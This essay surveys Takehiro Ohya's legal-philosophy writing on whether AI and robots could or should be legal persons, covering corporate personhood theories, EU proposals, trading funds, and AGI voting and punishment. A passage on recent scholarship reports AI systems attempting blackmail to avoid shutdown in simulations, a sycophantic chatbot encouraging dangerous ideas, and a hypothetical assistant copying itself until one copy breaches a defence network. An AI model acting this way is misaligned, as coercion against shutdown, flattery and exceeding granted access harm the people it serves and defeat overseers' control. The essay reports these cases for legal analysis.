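# Takehiro Ohya on legal personhood for AI and robots

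## What a legal person is, and Ohya's view of corporations

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Human beings, companies and foundations have it. Since 2016, the Japanese legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya has asked whether AI systems and robots could and should have it too, and what would follow if they did.

Ohya is a professor at Keio University in Tokyo. His staff profile there, *Ohya, Takehiro*, lists his main interests as the philosophical basis of legal interpretation and the effect of information technology on legal and political systems. He graduated in law from the University of Tokyo in 1997, went to Nagoya University in 2001 and moved to Keio in October 2015. NII's *OHYA Takehiro*, his entry in a national database of researchers, lists him as leader of a 2024–2027 project on AI technology and the "transformation of person".

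He has also served on AI panels at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Cabinet Office, and worked on the guidelines for AI businesses that Japan issued in April 2024. In an interview with Suzuki, *法哲学の視点で AIを考える* ("Thinking about AI from the standpoint of legal philosophy"), Ohya explained why a philosopher was involved. Most legal scholars start from existing statutes and argue over how to apply them. No statute dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Ohya means intelligence able to solve varied problems that its designers did not foresee, so somebody had to work out the concepts first.

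Scholars still disagree about whether AI should have legal personality. In October 2026, the Legal Theory Blog post *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* announced a paper in which Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject legal personality for AI and argue that liability must ultimately attach to natural or juridical persons.

### Persons and things in Japanese law

In law, a natural person is an individual human being. Under Article 3 of Japan's Civil Code, the enjoyment of private rights begins at birth. A juridical person (*hōjin*) is a non-human bearer of rights and duties that exists because a statute provides for it, such as a company or a school corporation. In his 2024 paper *AGI と社会と人類と* (official English title *AGI, Society, and Human Being*), Ohya uses "legal personality" only for what both kinds of person share, which is the capacity to hold rights, form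 an intention and act with legal effect. He thinks non-lawyers often get this wrong because they use *hōjin* sometimes for that shared status and sometimes for companies and similar bodies.

A juridical person doesn't need to have any people in it. When someone dies and nobody knows whether there is an heir, Article 951 of the Civil Code makes the dead person's property a juridical person, and a liquidator manages it.

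Companies come close to natural persons in some respects. In a 1970 case about a political donation by the steelmaker Yahata, the Supreme Court held that the constitution's provisions on the rights and duties of the people also apply to Japanese juridical persons, as far as the nature of each provision allows. This means that an entity without a body or a childhood can invoke some constitutional rights. Saito (2023), in *「法人の人権」論の消失点* ("The vanishing point of the 'human rights of juridical persons' debate"), thinks that the nature of human rights calls for more caution than the ruling showed.

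Everything that is not a person is a thing, whether it is a window, a dog or a mountain.

### Why the law needs the distinction

Ohya explained the purpose of this division in a talk of 15 December 2018, which the research institute RIKEN has published. In *自律・代理・信頼* ("Autonomy, agency, trust"), he starts from the idea that every accident has a default outcome. Suppose a courier reverses a van into a shop window and a new pane costs 300,000 yen. Before any legal rule applies, the shopkeeper bears the loss because it was her window. Japanese speakers call leaving it there *nakineiri*, swallowing a wrong in silence, and most people will not accept that. So the law moves the loss after the accident. A court can make the courier pay because he was careless, a statute can make someone pay regardless of fault, or insurance can spread the cost over many people.

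The courier, however, knows the rule before he reverses the van. He can foresee that backing up without looking may cost him 300,000 yen, so he looks, or parks across the road. Even if he misjudges the distance, he has a reason to brake and limit the damage. The rule applies after harm occurs, but it also guides conduct beforehand. Ohya credits this observation to Lawrence Lessig, the American constitutional scholar who wrote *Code* (1999), and draws it as a loop. A legal rule attaches a sanction to certain conditions, people anticipate the sanction and act so that the conditions do not arise, and trouble becomes rarer.

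The preventive half of the loop matters because damages, the other half, are a weak remedy. In *A Dialogue between Jurisprudence and Legal Philosophy* (2017), his book with Ando, Ohya remarks that damages never put a victim back where she would have been without the harm. Money may be a bad measure of the harm, some opportunities will not return, and the wrongdoer may be unable to pay in full. His example is the Fukushima nuclear accident.

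The loop works only if someone can foresee a result and avoid it. Ohya calls these two abilities together autonomy, and in his account it is why lawyers distinguish persons from things. The courier has both abilities. The delivery company has no eyes or hands, but a set procedure lets lawyers attribute decisions and acts to it, and a company that expects to pay for broken windows can fit cameras to its vans. Children and people with dementia have these abilities in part, and the law gives them support or supervision to match.

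If a dog breaks the window, addressing the rule to the dog is pointless, so the law addresses the owner, who can keep the dog on a lead. If a volcano breaks the window, nobody is responsible for the loss, and Ohya says all we can do is pray.

The same distinction applies in private law. A contract between the shopkeeper and a glazier binds only the two of them, because each chose to accept it, but her ownership of the window holds against everyone. Since the window is not a party to any agreement, statute rather than agreement has to define what ownership involves.

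This account explains what the category of person does without specifying what persons are made of. It is therefore unusually open to machines, since anything that could foresee and avoid a sanction would seem to qualify. But it does not quite fit the persons that Japanese law recognizes. A newborn baby has full rights and an ownerless estate is a legal person, though neither can foresee anything, and only the estate's liquidator can take care. The account explains why a legal system must have some members who can anticipate and choose, but not why it has admitted others who cannot.

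Ohya adds two conditions, that people can understand the rule and that they can obey it. His slides connect both to the American jurist Lon Fuller's idea of legality, and he worries that modern societies are becoming too complicated to meet them. Other ways of steering people require no foresight. In the departure lobby of Nagoya's airport, where Ohya says he inspected every sofa, armrests divide the seats so that no three in a row are unobstructed, and travellers cannot lie down whether or not they know the rules. Ohya returned to this contrast in a 2021 paper, *Society 5.0 と人格なき統治* ("Society 5.0 and governance without personhood"), about systems that treat human beings as objects of observation and no longer as agents who decide for themselves.

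### Are groups real?

The delivery company entered the loop through a procedure for attributing decisions to it. Whether anything real corresponds to that attribution is an old dispute. Goto (2020), in *続・法人学説の再定位* ("Repositioning theories of the juridical person, continued"), returns to the German jurists who gave the dispute its classic form.

Friedrich Carl von Savigny, whose view is called fiction theory, held that "person" originally means the same as "human being". The state may extend the word to other bearers of rights by a fiction, but only for legal purposes and, in private law, only so that they can hold property. A company in this sense cannot think or decide, so human representatives have to act for it, much as a guardian acts for a small child. Otto von Gierke, whose view is called reality theory, answered that a human association is a real, composite person with a will of its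 own. When a company's organ acts within its powers, the company itself acts, just as I grip something when my hand grips it. On this view, the state confirms the association's personhood but does not create it.

Ohya's exchange on the subject with Kaoru Ando, another legal philosopher, appeared in 2015 in two successive issues of the law journal *Hōgaku Kyōshitsu* and became the second part of the 2017 book. Its title translates roughly as "Groups, and groups alone". Ando, the reality theorist, argues that groups exist and do not reduce to their members, and then makes the stranger claim that only groups exist, because an individual human being is a group too. This claim has some appeal. Someone who says that a company is nothing more than its employees, because the employees do all the causal work, has no obvious reason to stop at employees, since organs and cells do the causal work inside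 them.

Ohya defends fiction theory, and the last section of his reply bears the title "Personality as fiction". He holds that legal personality is something people posit for reasons of policy, and he applies this to human beings as much as to companies. His 2018 talk gives the idea some history. The "individual" of modern law was for a long time a mature man with property who stood for a whole household. Ohya calls that household a juridical person in all but name, and concludes that the legal individual and the human organism were never quite the same thing. (He also uses the gap to suggest that a human being and an AI assistant might count as one legal unit.)

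Although Ando and Ohya are opponents, neither accepts that natural and juridical persons differ in kind. Ando treats humans as one more sort of real group, while Ohya treats the personality of both kinds of person as a legal construction. Both differ from the German jurists Savigny and Gierke, who gave humans a special status. Savigny reserved natural legal capacity for human beings. Gierke thought that every human being has a claim to recognition that no legislator can override, and that associations have no such claim. The modern debate has dropped this special status, and the argument about machines depends on its absence.

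### From corporations to machines

Ohya (2016), *自律と責任における顕教と密教* ("Exoteric and esoteric doctrine in autonomy and responsibility"), a two-page handout for a ministry meeting on 2 February 2016, begins with accidents for which nobody seems to be at fault. If a self-driving van replaces the courier, its designer is liable for harm that he foresaw or should have foreseen. But if the van has gone on learning and now behaves in ways that no one could have predicted, the designer may not have been negligent. One could blame the person sitting in it, but Ohya asks what the point of the AI would then be. The shopkeeper may end up bearing the loss. One way to fill this gap in liability would be to recognise the "machine intelligence" itself as a person.

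Ohya then brings in the debate with Ando. He suggests that because natural and juridical persons do not differ in what they are, and policy posits legal personality, policy could posit it for machine intelligence too. He supports this with a point about fault. Courts today focus more on what a defendant could have known and should have expected than on what he actually thought, and a being with no inner life could meet or fail such a standard.

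The argument seems sound within fiction theory, because if a statute can make a dead man's furniture a legal person, nothing in the concept of a person rules out doing the same for a van. But this shows only that a legislature *could* do so. It would still need a reason, and Ohya later distinguished personality granted because it is useful from personality owed to a being because of what it is.

The step is also less secure for anyone who agrees with Ando. If legal persons are real agents that exist before the law recognizes them, supporters would first have to show that the machine is such an agent, and a ministry cannot settle that by decree. Gierke would have rejected the step entirely, because he thought that only human will, whether of an individual or an association, qualifies something to hold rights.

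In the same handout, Ohya notes another difference between companies and machines. Until now, whenever a company has acted, some human being has moved his or her body. The foresight loop reaches companies through such people, as when a director worries about damages and tells the drivers to slow down. A self-driving van acts with no such human in between. Either the van itself must respond to the prospect of a sanction, or the rule will in practice influence its owner or maker, as it does with the dog. In 2016, Ohya worried instead about whether the public would accept a legal order that openly treated personality as a device.

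In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Ohya reports that the civil lawyer Takashi Uchida dismisses the debate over the nature of juridical persons in his textbook on the Civil Code (2000). Uchida argues that companies are established economic actors, that the legal techniques for dealing with them are complete, and that the theories no longer help anyone solve actual problems. Taro Suizu, who commented on the Ando–Ohya exchange from the perspective of civil law, thinks each theory describes a different aspect of the same thing. The law would have nothing to deal with without some social reality, and legal personality obviously comes from the law, so he sees no point in asking whether a company is "really" a social reality or a creation of the law.

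Goto objects that the judgment that these theories have served their historical purpose is itself a product of its time. Still, Uchida seems right that the choice of theory makes little practical difference for companies. The shopkeeper will recover her 300,000 yen from the delivery firm whichever theory the judge prefers. But Uchida's reason is that the legal rules for companies are already in place. No such rules exist for a self-driving van. Someone would have to decide what property it could own and pay damages from, and who would represent it in court. Those decisions depend on why one wants the van to be a legal person.

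## Two grounds for making AI a legal person

In his 2024 paper, Ohya distinguishes two reasons for treating something as a legal person. Essential personhood (*honshitsuteki jinkakusei*) is personhood we owe to a being because of what it is. Instrumental personhood (*shudanteki jinkakusei*) is personhood we grant because it is useful to us.

Arguments for animal rights usually take the essential form. Dogs and cats feel pain as humans do, so they should have the same right not to suffer it without good reason. If the capacity to suffer makes something a person, people would have to stop using animals altogether, and Ohya notes that this might make survival harder for some of them. Anyone who accepts the argument has to accept that result. Philosophers call such arguments deontological because they concern what duty requires, whatever the consequences.

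Instrumental arguments justify legal personhood by its consequences, without requiring that the entity deserve it. Ohya's everyday example is the company. Under the Civil Code, several people can pool their money and run a business by contract, without creating a new legal person. Companies developed anyway because a business with its own legal personality is more stable, lasts longer and can grow more easily.

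### The heirless estate

Ohya's limiting case is the heirless estate, which, unlike a company, has no people in it. Suppose that the shopkeeper with the broken window dies, and no one knows whether she has relatives. If her belongings had no owner, Article 239 of the Civil Code would let anyone who took the till or the chairs keep them, but they would have to return everything if a nephew later appeared. Article 951 prevents this by making the estate a juridical person.

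If the nephew appears, he inherits as of the day she died, and under Article 955 the juridical person counts as never having existed. If nobody appears, the estate's liquidator pays her creditors and the people named in her will. Someone who nursed her can then ask for a share, and the state takes what is left.

Ohya concludes that the law can posit personality wherever there is enough need for it, without considering the nature of the thing. This kind of personality amounts to little. Under Article 955, the law can cancel the estate's personality retroactively to its first day without wronging anyone, which it could not do to a being with a claim to be a person.

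The heirless estate is a limited model for machines. In the second part of *AI への法人格付与に関する私法上の覚書* ("Private-law notes on granting legal personality to AI"), Hiroki Okamoto, a private-law scholar at the University of Tsukuba, calls it extremely exceptional because it exists only to settle one person's affairs and then disappear. Okamoto adds that when the law gives property legal personality, it does so for the people who use the property. So the estate is little help in designing legal personality for a self-driving van that would be on the road for ten years and run up debts.

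### Electronic persons and Roman slaves

On 31 May 2016, the Legal Affairs Committee of the European Parliament proposed in a draft report that robots be given the status of "electronic person". Ohya classes the proposal as instrumental because, for the time being, the committee wanted the status to make taxation easier and to settle who pays when a robot injures someone. The report's preamble did acknowledge that more autonomous robots would eventually raise a question about their nature, and whether they belong among natural persons, juridical persons, animals or objects.

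In 2016, the same committee commissioned a study that rejected legal personality for robots, as Fujiharu Yomo (2023) describes in *AI(人工知能)の私法上の法的性質についての一考察* ("A study of the legal nature of AI in private law"). The study argued that every juridical person has human beants behind it who act for it, and that a robot would have none. It also argued that compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would be a much more efficient way to pay victims. The Parliament nevertheless asked the European Commission, in a resolution of 16 February 2017, to examine several legal options, including a special status "in the long run" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused.

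In *AI に法的人格を付与する* ("Granting legal personality to AI"), published in Keio's law journal, the French jurist Philippe Chauviré (2025) notes that the EU abandoned the idea of legal personality for AI in its AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risks. In *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, Pizzetti (2025) observes that EU law still treats AI as a manufactured product. He would prefer a new category of "legal agency" for the most advanced systems, without equating them with human beings.

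Europe may not have given up much. The civil lawyer Masahiro Kurita, whom Yomo cites, thought that an electronic person would in substance be a fund with legal personality, and that private law would have absorbed it without changing its framework. That would make it similar to the heirless estate. The episode also shows a general weakness of instrumental arguments, which is that there may be another way to get the same benefit. If insurance pays the shopkeeper just as reliably, the instrumental case for making the van a person disappears, though an essential claim would be unaffected.

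Ohya's example of an essential argument comes from Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher in Turin, whose book *The Laws of Robots* (2013) compares robots with Roman slaves. In Roman law slaves were things, yet many traded and managed businesses. A master could give a slave a *peculium*, a sum of money or other property to trade with, which formally remained the master's. People who did business with the slave could enforce claims against this fund, and the master was liable only up to its value. If a delivery robot that orders its own tyres had a fund of 500,000 yen, the tyre dealer and the robot's owner would both know that the owner was liable for no more than that.

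Ohya classifies this as essential because Pagallo bases robots' limited capacity to act on their nature, which he places somewhere between that of animals and that of ordinary natural persons. The classification seems doubtful, since the fund is justified by a consequence, the protection of the owner and the dealer, and a slave who had one was still not a person. Pagallo himself later complained, in *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), that scholars and policymakers often confuse the legal agenthood of robots with legal personhood, and he urged policymakers to consider new forms of accountability and liability for what robots do in contracts. Izumo (2018), in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, likewise presents the peculium as an alternative to electronic personhood, which he thinks premature.

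The robot's trading fund is hard to classify under Ohya's two grounds because the nature of a thing often determines what is useful. Giving a trading fund to a hammer would be pointless. The robot's abilities are a reason to give it one, but they don't show that anyone owes it one. This connection between nature and usefulness is harder to see in the heirless estate, because the liquidator does everything on the estate's behalf.

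Yomo has a different worry about the Roman model. Roman slavery was in principle temporary, with slaves able to rise to citizenship, and the peculium was an exception that developed within the household. Robots are not in a comparable position, so he would not take the analogy very far.

### Would personality be useful?

Ohya concludes that lawmakers could give instrumental personhood to present AI if doing so brought some benefit. AGI is different, Ohya argues, because it raises the essential question. If a machine met some or all of the conditions by which we define human beings, we might have no choice but to recognise it as a person. This distinction is a good guide to which arguments are relevant, but the instrumental question would also apply to AGI. If an AGI were driving the van and broke the shop window, the shopkeeper would still want to be paid her 300,000 yen.

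Most Japanese private lawyers who have looked for a present benefit have not found much. In the first part of his study, Okamoto (2020) considers whether AI could have legal personality, and thinks the legal techniques for it already exist. Human beings don't need a minimum level of intelligence to have legal rights. The law can also limit what a juridical person may do and appoint representatives for anyone who can't act alone. Okamoto imagines rules to protect AI as a contracting party, such as contract forms that it can read and a guaranteed way to order electricity or repairs online. But he thinks it would be premature to use these techniques.

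In the second part, he examines two suggested needs for AI legal personhood. The first is that if AI produces a picture with no creative contribution from a human, someone might want the AI to own the copyright. Japanese policy discussions had so far concluded that copyright doesn't protect such a picture, so there was nothing for the AI to own. The second is that an "AI juridical person" could earn public trust by answering for its own ethical decisions, as companies do. Okamoto replies that AI can earn trust through its record, and that people would probably feel safer with a machine that belongs to a solvent company than with one that has to pay from its own funds.

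Yomo argues differently but reaches a position close to Ohya's instrumental personhood. For him, granting personality is a practical decision rather than a conceptual one, and anyone who proposes it should say whose interests it would protect and which legal effects would protect them, such as the ability to own property or to be a party in court. He adds that a proposal also needs social acceptance, because deciding who counts as a person reflects a society's values, which conflict and change. This makes his test harder to pass than Ohya's, since a theoretical benefit would not be enough if the public found the arrangement intolerable.

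Kunifumi Saito made the most businesslike proposal in *Granting juridical personality to artificial intelligence* (2017). He argues that most AI isn't meant to imitate a human being, and that the realistic need is for an investment vehicle. A juridical person would hold the rights and debts from the AI's transactions, to limit the liability of the people involved. Saito sees no need to remove human members or officers, even if the AI makes the decisions. In his view, an existing form of limited liability company would do, and its members could stay involved with suitable powers and responsibilities.

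Suppose three investors each put 5 million yen into such a company, it buys a self-driving van, and the van causes 50 million yen of damage. Because their liability is limited, the investors lose at most 15 million yen in total. If there is no insurance and nobody else is liable, the victims bear the remaining 35 million. That may be acceptable in return for new services, as it is with ordinary companies, but it shows that anyone who calls legal personality "useful" has to say whom it is useful to. Ohya introduced legal personality for machines as a way to stop the shopkeeper from bearing the loss, but here it could leave her with most of it.

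Okamoto sets Saito's proposal aside because it makes the company the legal person, with the AI making its decisions, rather than the AI itself. But he also considers using a foundation, which anyone in Japan can already set up by contributing property worth at least 3 million yen. That property could be an AI system. Since such a foundation may not distribute profits, the law lacks only a profit-making version. In the second part, Okamoto doubts that many people would want one when an ordinary company can use AI in its management.

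In the United States, AI might gain legal personality without any legislature deciding that it should. Yomo describes a technique devised by the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern. Someone sets up a limited liability company with one member and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the decisions of a piece of software. The member then transfers the necessary equipment to the company and leaves it, so that it becomes a legal person with no members, controlled by the software.

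Chauviré argues that a person can't be property, so if a developer's AI became a person, either the developer would lose the right to exploit it or the law would have to allow some kind of ownership of persons. Companies avoid this problem because investors own shares, and the company's will comes from its members' decisions. Parents manage their children's property, but they must do so for the children's benefit, whereas developers build commercial software for their own. An AI would also have no money unless someone provided it, so victims might win a judgment against what he calls an empty envelope. He sees one clear benefit, which is that the AI's own assets could guarantee victims at least some compensation when nobody can trace the cause of a malfunction and it is hard to hold the designer liable.

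Others see more reason to prepare. In a 2024 report on the history of the debate, Hiroshi Nakagawa thinks it has become realistic to argue that AI can do the legally significant work that companies do, such as making contracts. He cites Samir Chopra and Laurence White's view that economic conditions should decide what legal personality AI gets, and that refusing it outright is mere nostalgia. But being able to make contracts doesn't show that an AI has to be a party to them, since employees regularly make contracts for their companies without being parties themselves.

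### Does AI have interests of its own?

Okamoto noticed that people propose legal personality for AI less out of need than from an intuition that anything that matches human intelligence should have a similar place in law. For animals, by contrast, they propose it to provide protection. In Ohya's terms, the usual argument for AI is already essential, even when its supporters talk about convenience.

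So Okamoto also asks whether AI is fit to be a legal person, and he looks for the answer in how humans became equal before the law. For centuries, most people could deal with outsiders only through the head of their household. Following the Austrian jurist Eugen Ehrlich, he says this changed because ideas about individual dignity developed over a long time, and because people left those households, earned wages and began to buy and sell for themselves. Neither development supports personhood for AI, since no accepted philosophy gives it dignity and it does not trade on its own account.

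Ohya thinks that AI cannot qualify for legal personhood in private law until it has purposes of its own. A program can win at Go without any idea why it should want to win. If a sign on a wooden bridge forbids horses to cross, one has to know what the sign is for to work out whether an ox or a car may cross, and in his view deep learning only finds correlations. He illustrates what is missing with two children's stories by Nankichi Niimi. The fox in *Gon, the Little Fox* comes to some understanding with a human being, but that is not enough for private law. The fox in *Buying Mittens*, who takes coins to a shop because of the cold, does qualify.

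Okamoto's account of the technology is out of date. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes agentic systems that plan and act to achieve goals with little or no human oversight. An AI agent could now buy the mittens. But Okamoto's fox was cold, so buying them served its own interest. A system that orders mittens for a customer has a goal, but it doesn't obviously have any interest of its own in the purchase. The difficult question today is whose interests an AI's goals serve, and Okamoto's remarks about Go and bridges no longer settle it.

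His test does not apply to a juridical person, because its founders can set its purposes. An AI foundation would therefore need no aims of its own. This fits Ohya's view that the law can grant instrumental personhood to a thing regardless of what it is like.

More recent Japanese work considers AI that does have something at stake. In *Legal Personality and AI Rights of AGI* (2025), Yoshinori Okamoto holds that rights for AI are "primarily for AI's benefit", though they could also help humans live alongside superintelligence. The second reason is instrumental. The first does not quite fit either of Ohya's categories, because it appeals to a benefit for AI rather than for humans. It still seems to depend on an essential claim, since there is no reason to create rights for an AI's benefit unless its interests count.

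### Can anyone have a claim to a fiction?

Essential personhood is hard to reconcile with Ohya's own fiction theory. In his debate with Ando, he held that policy creates all legal personality, including that of human beings. If lawmakers invent personality, it is unclear how they could owe it to anyone.

The answer is to separate a moral claim to recognition from the legal act of recognising. Only a university can make someone a doctor of law, and she isn't one until it does, however good her thesis is. But if the thesis meets the standard, the university owes her the degree. Similarly, only the law can make an AGI a legal person, but the AGI might already have a moral claim to that status.

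The history of slavery shows why we need both ideas. When the law treated enslaved human beings as things, they were not full legal persons, and the fiction theory describes their status correctly. But we need a standard from outside that law to say that it wronged them.

Okamoto recounts a case in which a Japanese court made the same distinction. Lawyers sued the governor of Ibaraki in the name of the bean geese that wintered in part of the prefecture. They argued that the dignity of natural things gives them a right to survive, and therefore a right to appear in court. In February 1996, the Mito District Court answered that even if humans have an ethical duty towards natural things, it does not follow that those things have legal rights.

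The comparison with a university fails in one respect. A doctoral candidate who doesn't get her degree can sue because she is already a legal person, but the geese could not sue for legal status because they would have needed that status to sue. A being without legal personhood cannot enforce a claim to it, so others have to take up its cause, and they have interests of their own. Chesterman (2026) suggests that in a future with superintelligence, legal personality may depend less on how sophisticated the machines are than on whether humanity can preserve its "moral and institutional sovereignty". That might be a strong reason to refuse a machine legal personhood, but it would not show that the machine had no claim to it.

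Some tension remains in Ohya's wording. If "policy" covers only what benefits the existing members of society, there is no room for essential personhood, and even human beings are legal persons only while that suits everyone else. The fiction theory doesn't require this. It concerns who creates legal personality, and a legislature can create it because it believes it has a duty to. Ohya could therefore accept essential personhood by counting duties among the reasons of policy. He could also keep the narrower meaning and treat essential personhood as an argument that other people make. His 2024 paper fits either reading, since he asks what would follow if society accepted that AGI had essential personhood but never says that AGI has it.

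## Whether AGI could hold human rights, and what would follow

Ohya thinks human rights are an odd kind of right, and would prefer not to class them as rights. He told Suzuki that when someone holds an ordinary right, someone else owes them something. A shopkeeper can't demand a new window from a glazier she refuses to pay. A human right has no such counterpart. It isn't a claim on anyone in particular, it requires nothing in return, and its holder can neither waive it nor give it away. An AGI would therefore not have to pay debts or keep contracts to have human rights. It would only have to be the sort of being that has them, which is the claim Ohya calls essential personhood.

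### The test of traits

Philosophers have usually looked for a trait that humans have and other animals lack. Reason and language are the traditional candidates, but Ohya points out that they exclude some humans, such as patients in a persistent vegetative state and people with severe disabilities. The capacity to suffer is meant to include these people, though it isn't obvious that every such patient can suffer. It also includes every animal with a sufficiently developed nervous system, as advocates of animal rights intend. Some people have accepted these results. People once denied rights to non-white human beings, claiming that they lacked reason, and the American legal scholar Gary Francione accepts that all use of animals must stop.

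In a 2017 article on the rights of animals and AI, Ohya noticed that the trait animal advocates cite to extend rights to dogs, the capacity to suffer, would exclude AI, which he assumed doesn't suffer. The ability to argue, which dogs were denied rights for lacking, would instead qualify AI. Ohya (2023), in *AI, Evil, and Ethics*, mentions that GPT-4 had reportedly scored in the top 10% on a mock American bar exam, which plenty of intelligent humans would fail.

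Combining the two traits doesn't help much. Requiring both would again exclude humans who lack reason, while requiring only one would admit both dogs and chatbots. Japanese law avoids the problem for humans by granting them rights at birth without examining their reasoning, so only nonhumans would face a test.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, accept this asymmetry. They reject the idea that only humans can have rights, but they would recognise an AI as a natural person only if it met some or all of a list of conditions, including reasoning, autonomy, an identity that lasts over time, sentience and the ability to keep promises. A newborn would fail most of these conditions. Still, the asymmetry is easier to defend than it looks, because a registrar can count a new human being at birth but has no comparable way to tell when there is one more AI.

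### A being of a different kind

The reversal suggests that animals, humans and AI can't be ranked on one scale. In the 2023 essay, Ohya calls animals "subhuman", meaning they share much with us but fall short in some respects. The superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns about would be "superhuman", further along the same scale. Ohya expects AI to be neither, and calls a being that differs in kind from both humans and animals "althuman".

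The difference Ohya stresses is that AI lacks an inner life. A dog caught doing something forbidden may look away or hide the evidence, and we can read this as guilt. Ohya thinks AI has no consciousness or intent behind its behaviour, so we can't assume that its actions will be consistent with one another. He also says that AI cannot be evil. We blame a driver who hits three pedestrians to avoid hurting himself, but if a self-driving van did the same to protect its passenger, Ohya would call the van badly made and take any moral complaint to the manufacturer.

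Ohya doesn't find this reassuring. We judge what people tell us partly by what they stand to gain, and a court believes a confession more readily than a denial because confessing is against the defendant's interests. Ohya gives the example of a chatbot wrongly answering that Takehiro Ohya was a professional wrestler active in the United States in the 1980s. The chatbot gains nothing from this answer, so considering what it stands to gain doesn't warn us of the error.

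Ohya wrote this in June 2023 about AI "at the current stage", and some of it is now out of date. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that AI agents already pursue goals of their own, which emerge from training, instructions and circumstances that no human fully controls. They cite 2025 simulations in which leading systems with conflicting goals sometimes attempted blackmail, and a 2025 version of ChatGPT that had learned to please its users and encouraged dangerous ideas. The ChatGPT case weakens Ohya's point about motives. If a system tends to flatter, its praise deserves the same suspicion as a defendant's denial, so considering the speaker's motives can again help detect at least some errors.

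But Arbel and colleagues leave consciousness aside. They attribute goals to AI because this helps to explain and predict its behaviour. A system that blackmails someone to avoid a shutdown has an aim, but it may not understand that blackmail is wrong, and without that understanding it isn't a moral agent. Alexander and Simon consider the science of consciousness unsettled and conclude that current language models do not meet the leading criteria for natural personhood. So it is now too simple to say that AI has no intent, though it may still be true that today's systems cannot be evil.

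The althuman idea therefore needs better support than the lack of intent, and Ohya offers it. Inohara (2022), in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* ("Recent debates on the moral status of robots"), reports that Ohya considers the greatest obstacles to recognising AI as a holder of rights to be that AI may not exist as separate individuals and may not be vulnerable.

### One AGI or two hundred million?

In Ohya's account, humans are separate individuals because none of us has direct access to another's mind. We feel the pain in our own toes, but learn about another person's by seeing that the toe is red, watching their face or hearing them shout. Ohya thinks even a driver's apparent feel for the width of a car is an inference from what the body senses. He suggests that people developed language, and the habit of considering one another, because of this barrier between minds.

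AGI systems might not be separate individuals. Ohya's example is car navigation. Navigation devices already receive traffic reports and send back the car's speed and whether the wipers are on, from which the server can work out where it is raining. Suppose that such devices steer self-driving cars, and that the server picks routes to suit the traffic as a whole. It might send a van down a slow back street to keep the main road clear for others. If the van breaks a shop window there, it is unclear who chose the street. We could treat each device as an individual with a network connection, or could equally treat the whole system as the individual and the device in the van as one of its terminals. Ohya thinks that if communication within a system is transparent, the system contains either no individuals or only one. He compares the problem of living with such a being to Stanisław Lem's novel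 *Solaris*, in which scientists try to make contact with an ocean that covers a planet.

The answer matters for elections. In an invented example, there are 100 million human voters and an AGI with 200 million terminals. If the AGI counts as one individual, it gets one vote, and its right to take part in politics gives it almost no influence. If every terminal votes, the AGI has two thirds of the votes. Ohya expects all the terminals to vote the same way, so the AGI would win every election. He asks whether any system could avoid both results, and leaves the question open.

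An obvious compromise is to cap the AGI at, say, 10 million votes, about 9% of the new total. It could then no longer outvote everyone, but it could still decide close elections. If the humans split 52 million to 48 million, whichever side the AGI votes for wins. Counting each terminal as a twentieth of a voter produces the same 10 million votes, and would also let the AGI gain votes by switching on more terminals.

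Either way, someone has to choose the number. The usual principle that each individual counts equally doesn't settle it, because nobody knows how many individuals there are. Japanese law might make the choice harder. Elsewhere in his 2024 paper, Ohya cites a 1976 judgment in which the Supreme Court looked beyond whether each person had one vote, considered the number of voters per seat, and held the distribution of lower-house seats unconstitutional. A court that examines the weight of votes this closely would want a reason for giving an AGI's terminal a twentieth of a vote.

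In a one-page handout for a study group on information and communications law, Ohya (2021) mentions a more radical idea, Ken Suzuki's "dividual democracy". Voters can split or delegate their votes rather than having to give everything to one candidate with one package of policies. This drops the assumption that a voter has a single, undivided will, but it doesn't settle how many votes a network would start with.

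The voting dilemma is also weaker than it seems, because children and foreign residents have human rights in Japan but can't vote in national elections. The law could also grant protections one at a time. Okamoto discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Aoki to make animals juridical persons with a single right, to live out their natural lives without needless killing or abuse. An AGI could similarly be protected against deletion without being able to vote. Permanently excluding it from politics would be harder to justify, though, because children can vote once they grow up and foreigners can once they naturalise.

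AI has not developed quite as the navigation example suggests. Alexander and Simon describe a single language model with billions of short-lived instances, which appear, overlap and vanish on separate servers. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies consult other companies' systems, one of the systems involved gets into a defence contractor's network, and three months later nobody can establish which. These cases involve a lot of opacity, and by Ohya's test each instance might count as an individual. If instances could vote, the electoral roll would change every second as they appeared and vanished.

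Alexander and colleagues raised similar questions about legal personality in general. They asked which instance is the legal person if a company copies a model, whether it remains the same person after retraining, and whose obligations survive if two systems merge.

Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that blames Anna for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins separately. But if each is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing only one achieves nothing, and the law has to treat them as a unit. Ohya would presumably count two people in both cases, because neither twin can feel the other's pain.

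Counting agents by their goals seems right for deterrence, and it would make a navigation system with one traffic plan a single agent. But it would be a poor way to assign human rights, because a married couple who want all the same things still have two lives to protect and two votes.

Alexander and Simon think a robot's identity would be easier to establish if its own hardware held its long-term memory, did all of that robot's thinking and no other's, and could not be backed up. Officials could count such robots. The robots could also die, which bears on Ohya's other difficulty.

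### Punishing a being that does not die

Ohya takes his account of punishment from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who saw it as an artificial pain that the law inflicts to prevent the pain of crime. Ohya argues that both pains depend on vulnerability, the capacity to be injured and to die. The law forbids people to hurt one another because they can be injured. It can enforce the ban because offenders have a limited time to live, and prison takes some of it away. A five-year sentence takes an eighth of the remaining life of someone who expects to live another forty years, but for an AGI with no natural lifespan, the fraction shrinks towards zero. Ohya's 2016 handout refers to the manga *Ghost in the Shell*, in which an AI with unlimited time applies for asylum.

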